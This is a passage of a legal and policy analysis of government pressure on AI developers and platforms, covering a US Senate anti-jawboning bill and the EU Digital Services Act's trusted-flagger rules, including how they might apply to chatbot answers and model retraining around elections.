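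Any "person aggrieved" by a violation, including users, could sue. Plaintiffs could recover their actual losses and legal costs but not punitive damages, and the government would normally pay any judgment against an individual official. This would fill a gap left by *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), in which the Supreme Court refused to let people claim damages from federal officers for retaliation against speech unless Congress allows it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* notes that courts now dismiss cases when officials leave office. A claim for damages would survive a change of administration.

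The bill prohibits attempts at censorship, so its text supports the sponsors' claim that plaintiffs could sue even if the censorship failed. But the Constitution still requires an injury, and Congress cannot remove that requirement. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that a statutory violation alone is not enough of an injury to sue in federal court. A developer that resisted a threat could probably cite the threat itself or its legal fees as an injury, but a user whose chatbot never changed would have lost nothing. The bill would also let state attorneys general sue for their residents, but the Court has generally refused to let states bring such claims against the federal government, so that provision would face its own challenge.

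When the government asked a judge to dismiss a case, the plaintiff could request limited discovery, meaning access to the other side's evidence, before the judge decided. The judge could refuse. If the judge agreed, discovery would last up to 30 days, with one possible extension of up to 30 more, and would cover only what the plaintiff needed to answer the motion. The voter could use it to obtain the official's message and compare its date with the model's behaviour. Thirty days is short for obtaining training records from a developer that is not a party to the case.

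Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, calls the bill "not bad" but expects early discovery to help people with baseless claims. He notes that the *Murthy* plaintiffs had extensive discovery and still lost. Louisiana's attorney general says that discovery produced more than 20,000 pages and considers them proof of a censorship campaign. Both accounts are compatible with the Supreme Court's decision, because the pages showed extensive contact between officials and platforms but little about why a platform had restricted a given plaintiff. Discovery about a single message and a single model update might better show why a developer made a change.

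### Exceptions and the uranium example

An official accused of coercion could rely on three exceptions, but would have to prove that one applied. They cover lawful investigations and enforcement that respect the First Amendment, actions authorised by a warrant, and directions about the government's own use of a service. The last exception would protect most "neutrality" terms in federal contracts, as long as they concern the version of the model that the agency uses. It would be a poor defence for an official who used a contract to force changes to the public chatbot.

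The enforcement exception caused most of the argument about AI. As introduced, it covered federal and state law. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that the Commerce Committee adopted a substitute limiting the exception to federal law when it approved the bill 18 to 10 on 16 September. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the United States has no federal AI standards that officials could claim to be enforcing. She said that if an Energy Department employee asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, the company could sue the employee.

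Cantwell's example leaves out coercion. An employee who only asks, and who adds that the company is free to refuse, has not implied any penalty. But she is right that the exception would not help the employee if the company took the request as a threat. An agency with power over nuclear licences or federal contracts may find it hard to ask for anything without implying one. The bill protects only lawful expression, which further limits the danger, although some of what a model can say about enrichment is in published textbooks. Cruz disagreed with Cantwell's reading and promised to work with her on the AI provisions after the committee vote. Her amendment to remove AI providers and the public log from the bill failed by 15 votes to 13.

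### How well the bill fits a retrained model

The bill forbids coercion aimed at a "content action", which the introduced text defines differently for online services and AI systems. For an online service, the term includes changing a policy that affects moderation. For an AI system, it covers adding, altering or removing "information generated or provided" by the system, and limiting someone's interaction with it, but not changing a policy.

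Suppose a federal official threatened a developer until it trained its model to avoid discussing postal ballots. A voter could argue that the developer had altered the information the model generates. The government could answer that the developer had removed no existing answer, and that Congress had covered policy changes for online services but not for AI. The voter might reply that a chatbot on a public website is also an online service, because the bill borrows a broad definition from Section 230 that covers services giving many users access to a server. That argument would be weaker for a model like Gemma, which people can download and run on their own machines.

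Another difficulty is that the bill defines "information" as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so an AI provider's output counts only if it is protected speech. Conway declined to decide that question in *Garcia*. The bill's findings describe AI providers as critical for individual expression, so its sponsors evidently expected some outputs to qualify. A judge would still have to decide the point in the first contested case about a chatbot, and a government lawyer would have good reason to quote Conway.

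### The public log

The bill's logging duty is broader than its right to sue. It applies to messages, coercive or not, from federal officials to companies about expression on or from their systems. It expressly includes messages about a company's standards, processes or policies. A polite request to change a model policy would go into the log even if nobody could sue over it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would have a year to write standards for keeping these records. Agencies would then send new entries to a central portal at least every 120 days. The White House science office would publish a searchable description of each message, including any request for a content action. Officials could redact material that the Freedom of Information Act exempts, but the leaders of two congressional committees would see the unredacted versions. Classified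 information and messages about child sexual abuse material would be kept out of the log. Inspectors general would audit the agencies every two years. A company could use the website to complain about an official.

For someone in the voter's position, this could be more useful than the right to sue, because it would reveal that an official had written to the developer. It would not reveal what the developer did next, since the duty covers only messages from officials to companies. The entry could also come too late for an election, because an agency that wrote to a developer in early October could lawfully wait until after the November vote to send it.

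Masnick expects the log to be burdensome to comply with, but also to show that most contact between officials and companies is routine. The log could also create problems for CAISI's capability flags, since a published summary of an unclassified weakness might help attackers unless an exemption covered it. Testers might respond by writing less down.

The bill's reach over the official flags and complaints already made to developers would be uneven:

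| Message | Could someone sue under the bill? | Would it go into the public log? |
|---|---|---|
| The election office's flag about envelopes | No, because the office belongs to a state | No |
| Bailey's letters from Missouri | No, for the same reason | No |
| Blackburn's letter about Gemma | Probably not, since legislators are not usually "officers" of the United States | Probably not |
| CAISI's reports on what models can be made to say | Only if CAISI threatened or implied a penalty | Yes, unless classified |
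| Neutrality terms for the government's own chatbot | No, under the exception for official use | No |

State officials sent many of the most pointed letters about chatbots, so the bill would miss much of the pressure that developers have faced. But it could reach some private reporters because it counts contractors and consultants as employees. A hotline working under a federal contract might be liable for a threat even if it would not be a state actor under the *Ackerman* reasoning.

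The bill has bipartisan support. Three Democrats voted for it in committee, and its backers include the American Civil Liberties Union, FIRE and Americans for Tax Reform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) praises it for targeting coercion while leaving officials free to inform and persuade. The full Senate and the House must still pass the bill before it can become law.

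A companion proposal draws that distinction less clearly. Cruz agreed to put a bill by Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, on the committee's next agenda. The bill would remove a social media platform's Section 230 protection if the platform based content decisions on government communications, except for legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes. As Roll Call describes the bill, a platform could lose this protection even if the government made no threat. If an election office pointed out a false post about ballot envelopes and the platform corrected it for that reason, the platform could lose its immunity, so it would be safer ignoring the office.

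## Trusted flaggers under the EU Digital Services Act

Senator Schmitt's bill would remove a platform's immunity if it acts on an official's report. European law creates nearly the opposite risk, because a platform can lose its immunity by ignoring a report that clearly identifies something illegal. The DSA also requires online platforms to prioritize reports from trusted flaggers. It is less clear whether these rules apply to a chatbot's answers. They are easier to follow if the false claim about undated envelopes appears in a user's social network post, the kind of material lawmakers had in mind.

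### From a notice to a decision

Article 16 of the final text (Council of the EU, 2022) requires any service that hosts users' material to let anyone report a specific item as illegal. The notice should explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location, name the sender and state that the sender believes the notice is accurate. The host must then decide in a timely, diligent and objective way and tell the sender the outcome.

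Illegal content means anything that breaks EU law, or a member state's law that is compatible with EU law. An election office that reports a voter's mistaken post about envelopes must therefore identify a law the post breaks, and in many member states an honest mistake about ballots probably breaks none. The office could still ask the platform to apply its own rules against misleading posts, but Article 16 doesn't cover that request.

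*Article 22 Digital Services Act* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) reports that the Dutch interior ministry flagged election disinformation to Facebook and Twitter for municipalities that had trouble reaching the companies. Facebook did not act on the disinformation flags, but it did restore government officials' blocked accounts when the ministry asked. Only five requests are known, so they show little except that a platform can refuse a ministry's request.

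A notice can also expose a host to liability. Article 6 protects a host from liability for users' illegal material while it does not know about it. Once it knows, it keeps the protection only if it acts quickly to remove or block access to the material. Under Article 16(3), a notice gives the host this knowledge if a diligent host could see from it that the item is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about an advertisement for forged passports would probably meet this test, but one that calls an insult to a politician defamatory might not, since defamation can depend on context and case law. A host that loses its protection is liable only if someone shows that it broke a law.

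Article 16(3) treats a trusted flagger's notice like anyone else's. In practice, an expert's notice is more likely to be precise enough to give the host actual knowledge of illegal content. The host then risks more by leaving up illegal content, for which it may have to pay damages, than by removing lawful content, which annoys a user who can appeal. Van de Kerkhof calls the resulting worry "rubberstamping", where a platform restricts whatever a trusted body reports without looking closely.

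### What priority requires

Article 22 applies to online platforms, which are hosts that also spread their users' material to the public, and exempts most small companies. Platforms must have measures in place to prioritise notices that trusted flaggers submit within their designated field, and to decide on them "without undue delay". A hotline designated for child protection, for example, gets no priority for a notice about counterfeit shoes.

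The DSA sets no deadline in hours for handling trusted flaggers' notices. The Commission proposes in draft guidelines published on 29 May 2026 that platforms should, on average, handle these notices faster than other notices about the same type of illegal content. BVDW (2026), a German association of digital companies, would prefer to use the median instead of the average. If a platform decides nine notices in two hours each and takes ten days over a difficult tenth, its average is almost 26 hours and its median is two hours.

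BVDW also objects that the Commission goes into too much detail, for instance by recommending dedicated contact points and software links for flaggers. It argues that Article 22(8) lets the Commission issue guidelines on awarding, suspending and revoking the status, but not on how platforms process notices. The article's wording supports this reading. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) calls the additional material "interpretative guidance". None of the guidelines will be binding, but BVDW expects regulators and auditors to treat them as a benchmark.

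An order under Article 9 is different from a trusted flagger's notice. A national court or authority issues it under another law, and that law obliges the platform to comply. Article 9 sets minimum standards for the order and requires the platform to report what it did in response.

| | Ordinary notice | Trusted flagger's notice | Article 9 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | Anyone | A body that a national regulator has approved, in its own field | A court or authority with a legal power to order action |
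| What it should contain | Reasons, exact location, sender's details, statement of good faith | The same | Legal basis, reasons citing a specific provision, location, ways to challenge it |
| Where it applies | No limit stated | No limit stated | Only as far as strictly necessary |
| Must the platform remove the item? | No, but ignoring a clear notice can end its immunity | No, with the same risk | Yes, if the underlying law requires it |

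An election authority with a legal power to order the removal of false voting information would have to cite that power, explain how the envelope post broke the law, and tell both the platform and the author how to challenge the decision. If it were also a trusted flagger, it could send a notice instead and skip most of these steps.

### Becoming a flagger and losing the status

A body applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national DSA regulator, in the member state where it is established. It must have particular expertise in detecting illegal content, be independent of online platforms, and submit notices diligently, accurately and objectively. The independence requirement does not extend to governments.

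The number of flaggers grew from 16 in January 2025, by van de Kerkhof's count, to more than 70 in May 2026 and 90 in November. Jahangir reports that the current flaggers include anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. The few public bodies include the financial supervisors of Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, which flag scams and fraud. No police force or EU agency is on the list.

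Trusted flagger status is valid across the EU, although national laws differ. Van de Kerkhof gives the example of Hungary, which restricts advertising with LGBT content that is lawful elsewhere. If a Hungarian flagger reported such an advertisement, an inattentive platform might remove it in every country. The platform could instead block it only in Hungary, but even there the national law counts only if it complies with EU law, which moderators are poorly placed to judge.

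At least once a year, flaggers must publish a report that sorts their notices by platform, type of content and the action the platform took. If a platform has evidence that a flagger has sent many imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must send that evidence to the coordinator that approved the flagger. If the coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it must suspend the flagger's status until the investigation ends. It must revoke the status if the flagger no longer meets the three conditions, but it must first give the flagger a chance to respond. Separately, Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who often sends manifestly unfounded ones.

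These checks depend heavily on platforms noticing and reporting mistakes. Van de Kerkhof writes that applicants generally demonstrate their objectivity by pointing to successful notices, and thinks platforms have little interest in disagreeing with flaggers.

### How many notices, and how many removals

Trusted flaggers send about 0.1 percent of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to the Commission's draft as quoted by Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations. BVDW adds that many smaller platforms have received very few notices from flaggers or none at all. Individual flaggers can still be busy. e-Enfance/3018 (2026), France's first trusted flagger, handled 124,500 requests in 2025 through its national helpline for young people facing harassment and other online dangers, though these were not notices to platforms.

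There is much less evidence about how often platforms agree with expert reporters. An evaluation cited by van de Kerkhof found that, under an earlier German law on social media, platforms removed 18 percent of what recognised complaints bodies reported and 14 percent of what individuals reported. Both rates are far below California's 98 percent. Copyright is a worse case. A 2017 study found that platforms removed much more of what rights holders reported through privileged channels, often without much review.

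Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, reports that a study the Commission released with its draft guidelines identified 47 voluntary schemes outside Article 22. Platforms ran 31 of them, civil society groups 12 and governmental organisations four, and some covered elections. The priority channel in the postal-ballot example is more like these schemes than like Article 22, because the developer chose to open it.

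Voluntary schemes also leave a gap in the DSA's safeguards. Article 22 gives priority only to notices about illegal content, but van de Kerkhof notes that Amazon, Facebook and Instagram planned to add official flaggers to their existing portals, which usually also accept reports under the platform's own rules. Flaggers don't have to include those reports in their annual figures. If a user appeals because a post was lawful, the platform can cite its terms of service instead and keep the post down. A government body could therefore get lawful posts removed.

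### Paragraph 31 of the draft guidelines

In paragraph 31 the Commission recommends that a national authority with the power to issue Article 9 orders should not also be a trusted flagger. It makes an exception for a department that has "sufficient management and operational autonomy" from the rest of the authority and no power to issue such orders.

The recommendation comes with two examples. In the first, a market surveillance authority should not get trusted flagger status. In the second, a platform treats notices from a public body's autonomous department as removal orders, so even a department that satisfies the exception could have the effect the Commission wants to prevent.

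The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* argues that the exception should be removed. The group, whose members include technology companies, human rights organisations and academics, complains that the Commission gives no criteria for "sufficient" autonomy. It also points out that a police unit may have no power to order removals but still be investigating the people whose posts it reports. A platform might hesitate to refuse such a unit, which, unlike a child protection hotline, would have an interest in the outcome.

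The Commission took comments until 10 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines in the second half of 2026. The guidelines were still a draft on 18 November. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national coordinators together, met the next day. Its published summary covers revised election guidelines but does not mention the ones on flaggers. The Commission could therefore still strengthen, weaken or drop paragraph 31.

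### Frontex

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed giving Frontex, the EU's border agency, a larger role online. A new Online Monitoring and Response Centre would watch public posts about borders and migration, notify platforms of illegal material and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove posts, or to hand over information about users under Article 10. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the plan.

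The Commission argues that smuggling networks use social media to organise illegal crossings. Critics accept part of this. *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, called it legitimate to remove advertisements for people smuggling. Frontex staff should be good at recognising such advertisements. The July crossings into Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, are weaker support for the plan. Thousands of migrants entered within a few hours, and social media reportedly played a central role. But a message telling people where a crowd is gathering is not obviously illegal, so the episode is a better argument for watching posts than for removing them.

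Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said Frontex would have to apply for trusted flagger status, and that she expected regulators to approve it because of its "special expertise". Since Frontex has its headquarters in Warsaw, the Polish coordinator would presumably assess the application, knowing that the Commission expected approval.

Gullo (2026) reports in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* that EFF and 27 other organisations asked the Commission to withdraw these powers. They mainly object that platforms would treat notices from Frontex as "proxy takedown orders", because Frontex could respond to a refusal by requesting a real order. They also doubt that national authorities would judge requests from an EU agency independently. Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the plan contradicts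 the Commission's own paragraph 31.

Read literally, paragraph 31 may not apply to Frontex, because it concerns national authorities that can issue orders, while Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. The Commission says its proposal respects the distinction between notices and orders. But the reason behind paragraph 31 applies to Frontex almost as well. Max Silverstein gave in to a commission that could only recommend prosecution, and a platform might likewise give in to an agency that could only request an order, although such an order would at least state reasons and be open to challenge. The conflict would also be easy to avoid. Frontex could keep the power to request orders and report illegal posts under Article 16 like anyone else, losing only the priority given to trusted flaggers' notices.

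A separate problem is that the centre would monitor lawful speech. Jahangir reports that its scope includes content related to disinformation and to the "instrumentalization of migration", meaning the use of migrants to put pressure on a country. Much of this is lawful opinion or error, and Frontex could not properly send Article 22 notices about that part. Its staff would still collect it, and a platform's general reporting portal might accept complaints about it. EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), an article by a coalition that opposes surveillance of migrants, adds that removals could keep people from finding legal help or sharing their experiences. Such collateral suppression would depend on how carefully platforms checked the notices.

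### Independent of whom?

Most participants in the consultation want flaggers to be independent, but they disagree about whose influence is more dangerous. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* focuses on the state. The two free expression groups want coordinators generally to refuse police forces, which can already use formal orders. They support the Commission's proposal that coordinators check applicants for political influence, and would add a warning about bodies too close to a government. The Global Network Initiative would make government-affiliated flaggers reapply every two years, since the status currently has no end date and a body's leadership or funding can change. It also notes that the draft calls for flaggers to disclose how they stay independent of platforms, but not of the state.

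Others worry more about commercial interests. EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups, opposes giving the status to police forces or copyright holders in its *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023), citing copyright holders' history of false claims. Copyright holders gain from every removal and lose little from a mistaken one. The Commission's draft would let them qualify after closer scrutiny, according to Brandstätter's *Private companies can become ‘trusted flaggers,’ EU digital law draft guidance says* (2026). BVDW objects to the extra scrutiny, arguing that Article 22 does not distinguish between commercial and non-profit applicants and that coordinators should judge them by the quality of their notices.

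Testing quality makes sense if someone independently checks a sample of notices. A test that only counts how many notices a platform accepted has the weakness van de Kerkhof describes, and large rights holders would probably pass it most easily.

Organisations that do this work defend it mainly by pointing to their expertise. e-Enfance/3018 employs psychologists, lawyers and child protection specialists who deal directly with harassed children, and many of its cases come from the people affected. Euroconsumers makes a similar argument for consumer groups, which hear from scam victims. It also defends working with platforms because partnerships show consumer groups how markets operate. The Commission agrees that taking money from a platform does not by itself disqualify a flagger. Allowing this may be necessary for small charities, but it is awkward because the law reserves the status for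 bodies independent of platforms.

### The American objection and HateAid

The US government has attacked European flaggers as censors of Americans. In July 2025, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report that called the DSA a foreign threat to American speech and criticised the role of government-approved flaggers.

On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. Two of them, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, lead HateAid, a Berlin organisation that supports victims of online abuse and had become a trusted flagger earlier that year. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of trying to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. Von Hodenberg and Ballon called the bans an act of repression and said they would not be intimidated.

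Article 22 does put legal pressure on companies, as the American complaint alleges. A platform can face a large fine if it fails to give flaggers priority, and can lose its immunity if it ignores a clear notice. If a platform removes a flagged post worldwide under its own terms, an American can lose a post that is lawful in the United States because a European body complained about it. But HateAid cannot fine a platform or order it to do anything, and the DSA penalises platforms for mishandling a notice, not for disagreeing with it. HateAid's flags have stronger legal backing than California's flags to Twitter did, but the accusation of coercion fits the regulators who can impose fines better than HateAid.

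The bans are themselves an official penalty for trying to influence what platforms publish. EFF and ARTICLE 19 asked the Commission to protect non-governmental flaggers from abusive campaigns that could undermine their independence. A flagger whose staff need to travel to the United States might now hesitate to report a well-connected American. The First Amendment would give the people banned little help, because the Supreme Court upheld the refusal of Ernest Mandel's visa.

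### Does the Charter bind a private flagger?

Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression. Article 51 applies the Charter to EU institutions and agencies, and to member states when they implement EU law. A private flagger is none of these, and van de Kerkhof concludes that fundamental rights do not bind it directly. Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to take users' fundamental rights into account when they enforce their terms, but it places no such duty on flaggers.

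Two arguments could support holding trusted flaggers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. First, the EU's Court of Justice has in some cases treated a private body as part of the state because it performed a public task with special legal powers. A trusted flagger arguably performs a public task, but faster treatment of its notices is a modest privilege compared with the power to issue orders. Second, the Court has applied a few Charter rights directly between private parties, including the ban on discrimination and the right to paid leave. Freedom of expression fits this approach less well because Article 11 describes it as a freedom from "interference by public authority". No EU court has yet ruled on flaggers, but the Charter probably doesn't bind them. American courts would probably reach the same result under *Halleck*.

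The Charter does bind the coordinator that approves a private flagger, so a user could argue that the coordinator should not have approved a body that habitually reports lawful speech. Whether the user can bring that challenge depends on national administrative law, van de Kerkhof explains. Only the coordinator that awarded the status can revoke it, so a user in Spain would have to pursue a Polish flagger through the Polish coordinator.

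A public flagger, such as Ireland's financial supervisor, acts for the state when it reports a post as a scam. Van de Kerkhof argues that its notices can interfere with expression because platforms may fear sanctions if they refuse. The state would then have to show that the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary. Article 22 might supply the legal basis for notices about illegal content, but not for complaints under a platform's terms of service. Israel's Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *Adalah* but likewise held that official requests are acts of the state and need a legal basis.

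The Charter would bind Frontex in everything it does, but enforcing it would be difficult. People can generally ask the EU courts to annul only acts with binding legal effects, and the Commission's main defence of the plan is that a flagger's notice has no such effects. If a platform removed a post after a notice from Frontex, the user might claim damages instead, but would have to prove that the notice, rather than the platform's own decision, caused the loss.

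## Whether EU flaggers can reach chatbot answers

A trusted flagger can report a social network post about undated envelopes because a user stored the post on a platform. A chatbot's answer is harder to fit into the DSA. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission labelled Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms, but it put ChatGPT in a different category, that of very large online search engines (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

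Both labels bring the DSA's strictest duties and apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts it at the end of December 2026. A breach can cost the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

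The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts by searching the web. OpenAI did not contest the label, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). Reddit and Roblox qualify as online platforms because their users spread third-party content to the public. The classification matters because only online platforms must give priority to flaggers' notices, and only hosting services must run the formal notice procedure. If ChatGPT is neither, an election authority in the EU has no special legal route for complaining about its answers.

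The platform label would also have benefited OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the label carried a host's immunity for users' material, and so would have implied that someone other than OpenAI supplied ChatGPT's answers.

### Who provided the answer?

The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by a user, at that user's request, but it does not make clear whether search engines qualify. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that they do, because they keep users' queries to personalise results. It applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT, which has to store prompts so that users can continue a conversation or return to it later. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about chatbots, based on the feedback they store.

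These arguments show at most that OpenAI hosts what the user typed, but a flagger would want to report the reply. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's outputs do not meet the definition. They cite Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that the model produces the text and the user only asks for it. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a company can lose a host's protection by giving up its neutrality, for instance by promoting its users' material. A company that writes the material itself is even less neutral than one that promotes it.

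A flagger could respond that the user asks OpenAI to store the whole conversation, including the answers. But the definition also requires that the user provided the information. That condition is easier to meet when the output is mostly the user's own work, such as a translation of a leaflet they wrote. A voter who asks about envelopes provides only the question, and the false rule comes from the model.

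### A private answer

Suppose a voter in the EU privately asks ChatGPT whether an undated ballot counts, and the answer describes a rule that no longer applies. Even if a court accepted the hosting argument, a trusted flagger's notice about the answer would get no priority, because only online platforms have to prioritize such notices. A service counts as an online platform only if it spreads information to the public, which the DSA's recitals explain as making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people, and only the voter has seen this answer.

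An ordinary notice would also be awkward, because it has to give the item's exact location and a private conversation has no address that an outsider can open. The election authority would have to ask the question itself and report the answer, but deleting that answer would not correct the model.

OpenAI offers a web form for reports of illegal content under Article 16 and says that a report may lead to removal, restriction or "other appropriate action". So an authority can probably get a complaint about an answer to OpenAI's staff. It is less clear that the DSA entitles the authority to a decision on it.

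### A reply that Grok posts on X

Grok can answer users in public threads on X, which the Commission designated as a very large online platform in 2023. Each of these replies has its own URL. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes a Commission source who said the Commission's conclusion about ChatGPT "would have been different" if the chatbot had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

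X could still argue that the notice rules do not cover Grok's replies. The rules concern information that users provide, and a chatbot's reply looks more like X's own statement. But under this argument, X would lose the immunity that protects hosts and would be liable for a defamatory reply as its publisher.

However, the user who tagged Grok in a public thread asked X to publish whatever Grok wrote there. A flagger reporting an illegal post should not have to work out first whether a person wrote it. Once other users repost or quote Grok's reply, their posts are ordinary user content. X also benefits from treating the replies as user content, so it may never argue that they aren't. Of the cases considered here, this is probably where a trusted flagger has the best claim to priority.

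The notice would achieve little, though, because neither Article 16 nor Article 22 requires X to change the model. X might remove the reply, but Grok could post the same claim in another thread.

### A shared or published chat

ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation that anybody can open. The hosting argument is much stronger for these shared conversations, because the user chose the conversation and asked OpenAI to make it available. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a Facebook post has plainly provided that post, and sharing the same text by link is hard to distinguish from that. The link also provides the exact location needed for a notice.

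Lorente and Gardhouse nevertheless conclude that sharing a link does not yet count as spreading information to the public, since ChatGPT has no public gallery or feed of shared conversations. On that view, people could still report a shared chat through an ordinary notice, but a trusted flagger's notice would get no priority. The conclusion is less convincing if somebody posts the link to a million followers, although the flagger could then report the post to the social network. Lorente and Gardhouse think Meta's chatbot may already spread information to the public, because Meta has added features that share users' conversations publicly.

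Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build by adding their own instructions and files, are even more like an ordinary platform. Their builders can list them publicly for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that most of them meet the definition of an online platform. If somebody built one that told voters to mail their ballots a week after the deadline, and national law prohibited this, a trusted flagger could claim priority for a notice about it.

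OpenAI could reasonably answer that custom GPTs fall outside the definition, which excludes a minor and purely ancillary feature of another service, such as the comments section of an online newspaper. Custom GPTs may be a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. The Commission's announcement relies only on web search and does not mention them. In any case, a notice about a custom GPT would concern its builder's instructions, and removing that GPT would not change ChatGPT's answers to anyone else.

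### Retraining as a way to reduce risk

ChatGPT's new duties as a very large search engine cover the whole service, so they are more relevant to retraining than a notice about one item is. Article 34 requires such a search engine to assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, functioning or use, including negative effects on elections and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Its examples include testing and adapting algorithmic systems, and starting or adjusting cooperation with trusted flaggers.

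OpenAI does not have to adopt any particular example, but it could open a priority channel for trusted flaggers to report wrong answers about voting, retrain the model on their reports, and present both steps to the Commission as risk reduction. This would be the closest European equivalent of the American election office's channel.

It would also drop Article 22's restriction to illegal content. False but lawful statements, such as an honest mistake about envelopes, can create a systemic risk to elections. A trusted flagger could therefore use a voluntary channel to get an answer changed even when Article 22 does not cover it.

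It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. In Stan's example, a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, which should fall under the DSA, and then discusses whom to vote for, which may not. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries. Since it starts these searches automatically, a voter may not know which kind of answer they have received. An outdated rule about envelopes is more likely to come from old training data than from an election authority's current website, so the answers more likely to contain such errors may be the ones the DSA doesn't cover.

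Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that Article 34 may still reach the chat function, because it also covers a service's "related systems". They acknowledge that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not its messaging, so designation need not extend to everything in an app. According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps. A practical reason to treat them together is that if the same model writes both kinds of answer, retraining it to improve one will probably affect the other.

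The duty to reduce risks could also count against a crude retraining. OpenAI must assess its risks every year, and again before it introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on them. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older services, because AI models change so often. Correcting one rule about envelopes would hardly require a new assessment. But if an update a few weeks before an election stopped ChatGPT from discussing postal ballots, it might require one, because it would deprive many voters of correct information. Under Article 35, companies must pay particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights, which include the Charter's freedom to receive information. On this reading, OpenAI would have to assess the collateral refusals as a risk.

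Outsiders would have some ways to check. Independent auditors review a designated company's compliance every year. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that vetted researchers can request data to judge whether the company's measures against systemic risks are adequate. A researcher might ask which model updates followed flaggers' reports and how refusal rates changed afterwards. American voters have almost no way to get this information. OpenAI could object that such a request would expose trade secrets.

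A voter could complain to a national coordinator, but only the Commission can enforce these duties. Verfassungsblog estimates that the Commission's investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, so a decision would come long after the election. In January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over the risks of building the chatbot Grok into the platform, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people.

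If the Commission finds a breach, it can order the company to fix it, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts. Long before then, Commission staff might suggest that OpenAI make its model more cautious about elections. Legally the suggestion would be a flag, but it would come from the body that can impose the fine. The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025. An American court applying *Vullo* would consider that power, but it would still look for a threat.

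### The draft election guidelines

On 10 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft revision of its election guidelines for very large platforms and search engines, with a consultation that closed on 23 November. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* describes five main changes. The change on AI-generated content mainly concerns deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Under the draft, platforms should label deepfakes clearly, keep the label when users share them, and quickly take down illegal deepfakes of candidates. None of the five changes is aimed at chatbots that give wrong answers about voting.

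Two of the other changes could still affect how companies respond to flags. The first would give political candidates dedicated channels to platforms, with swift handling of threats, harassment and impersonation. Candidates would be priority reporters with a greater personal stake in their reports than child protection hotlines have. The Commission wants platforms to treat all candidates neutrally, but a candidate who dislikes a chatbot's account of their voting record may well use the same channel to complain.

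Under the second change, platforms should test their algorithms for manipulation before each national election and keep a record of changes to their recommender systems in the six months before a vote. A recommender system chooses which items to show a user, so this record might not cover the retraining of a language model. If the Commission extended it to model updates, an auditor could see whether a chatbot began refusing questions about postal ballots soon after an authority's message.

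The Commission states that the draft is "content-neutral" and contains no suggestion or request to delete lawful content. In the existing guidelines, adopted before the 2024 European elections, the European Commission (2024) already tells companies to consider fundamental rights when they act to protect a vote. It also advises services that generate text to rely as far as possible on official sources for election information. A corrected answer about envelopes, with a link to the election authority, would follow that advice much better than a refusal.

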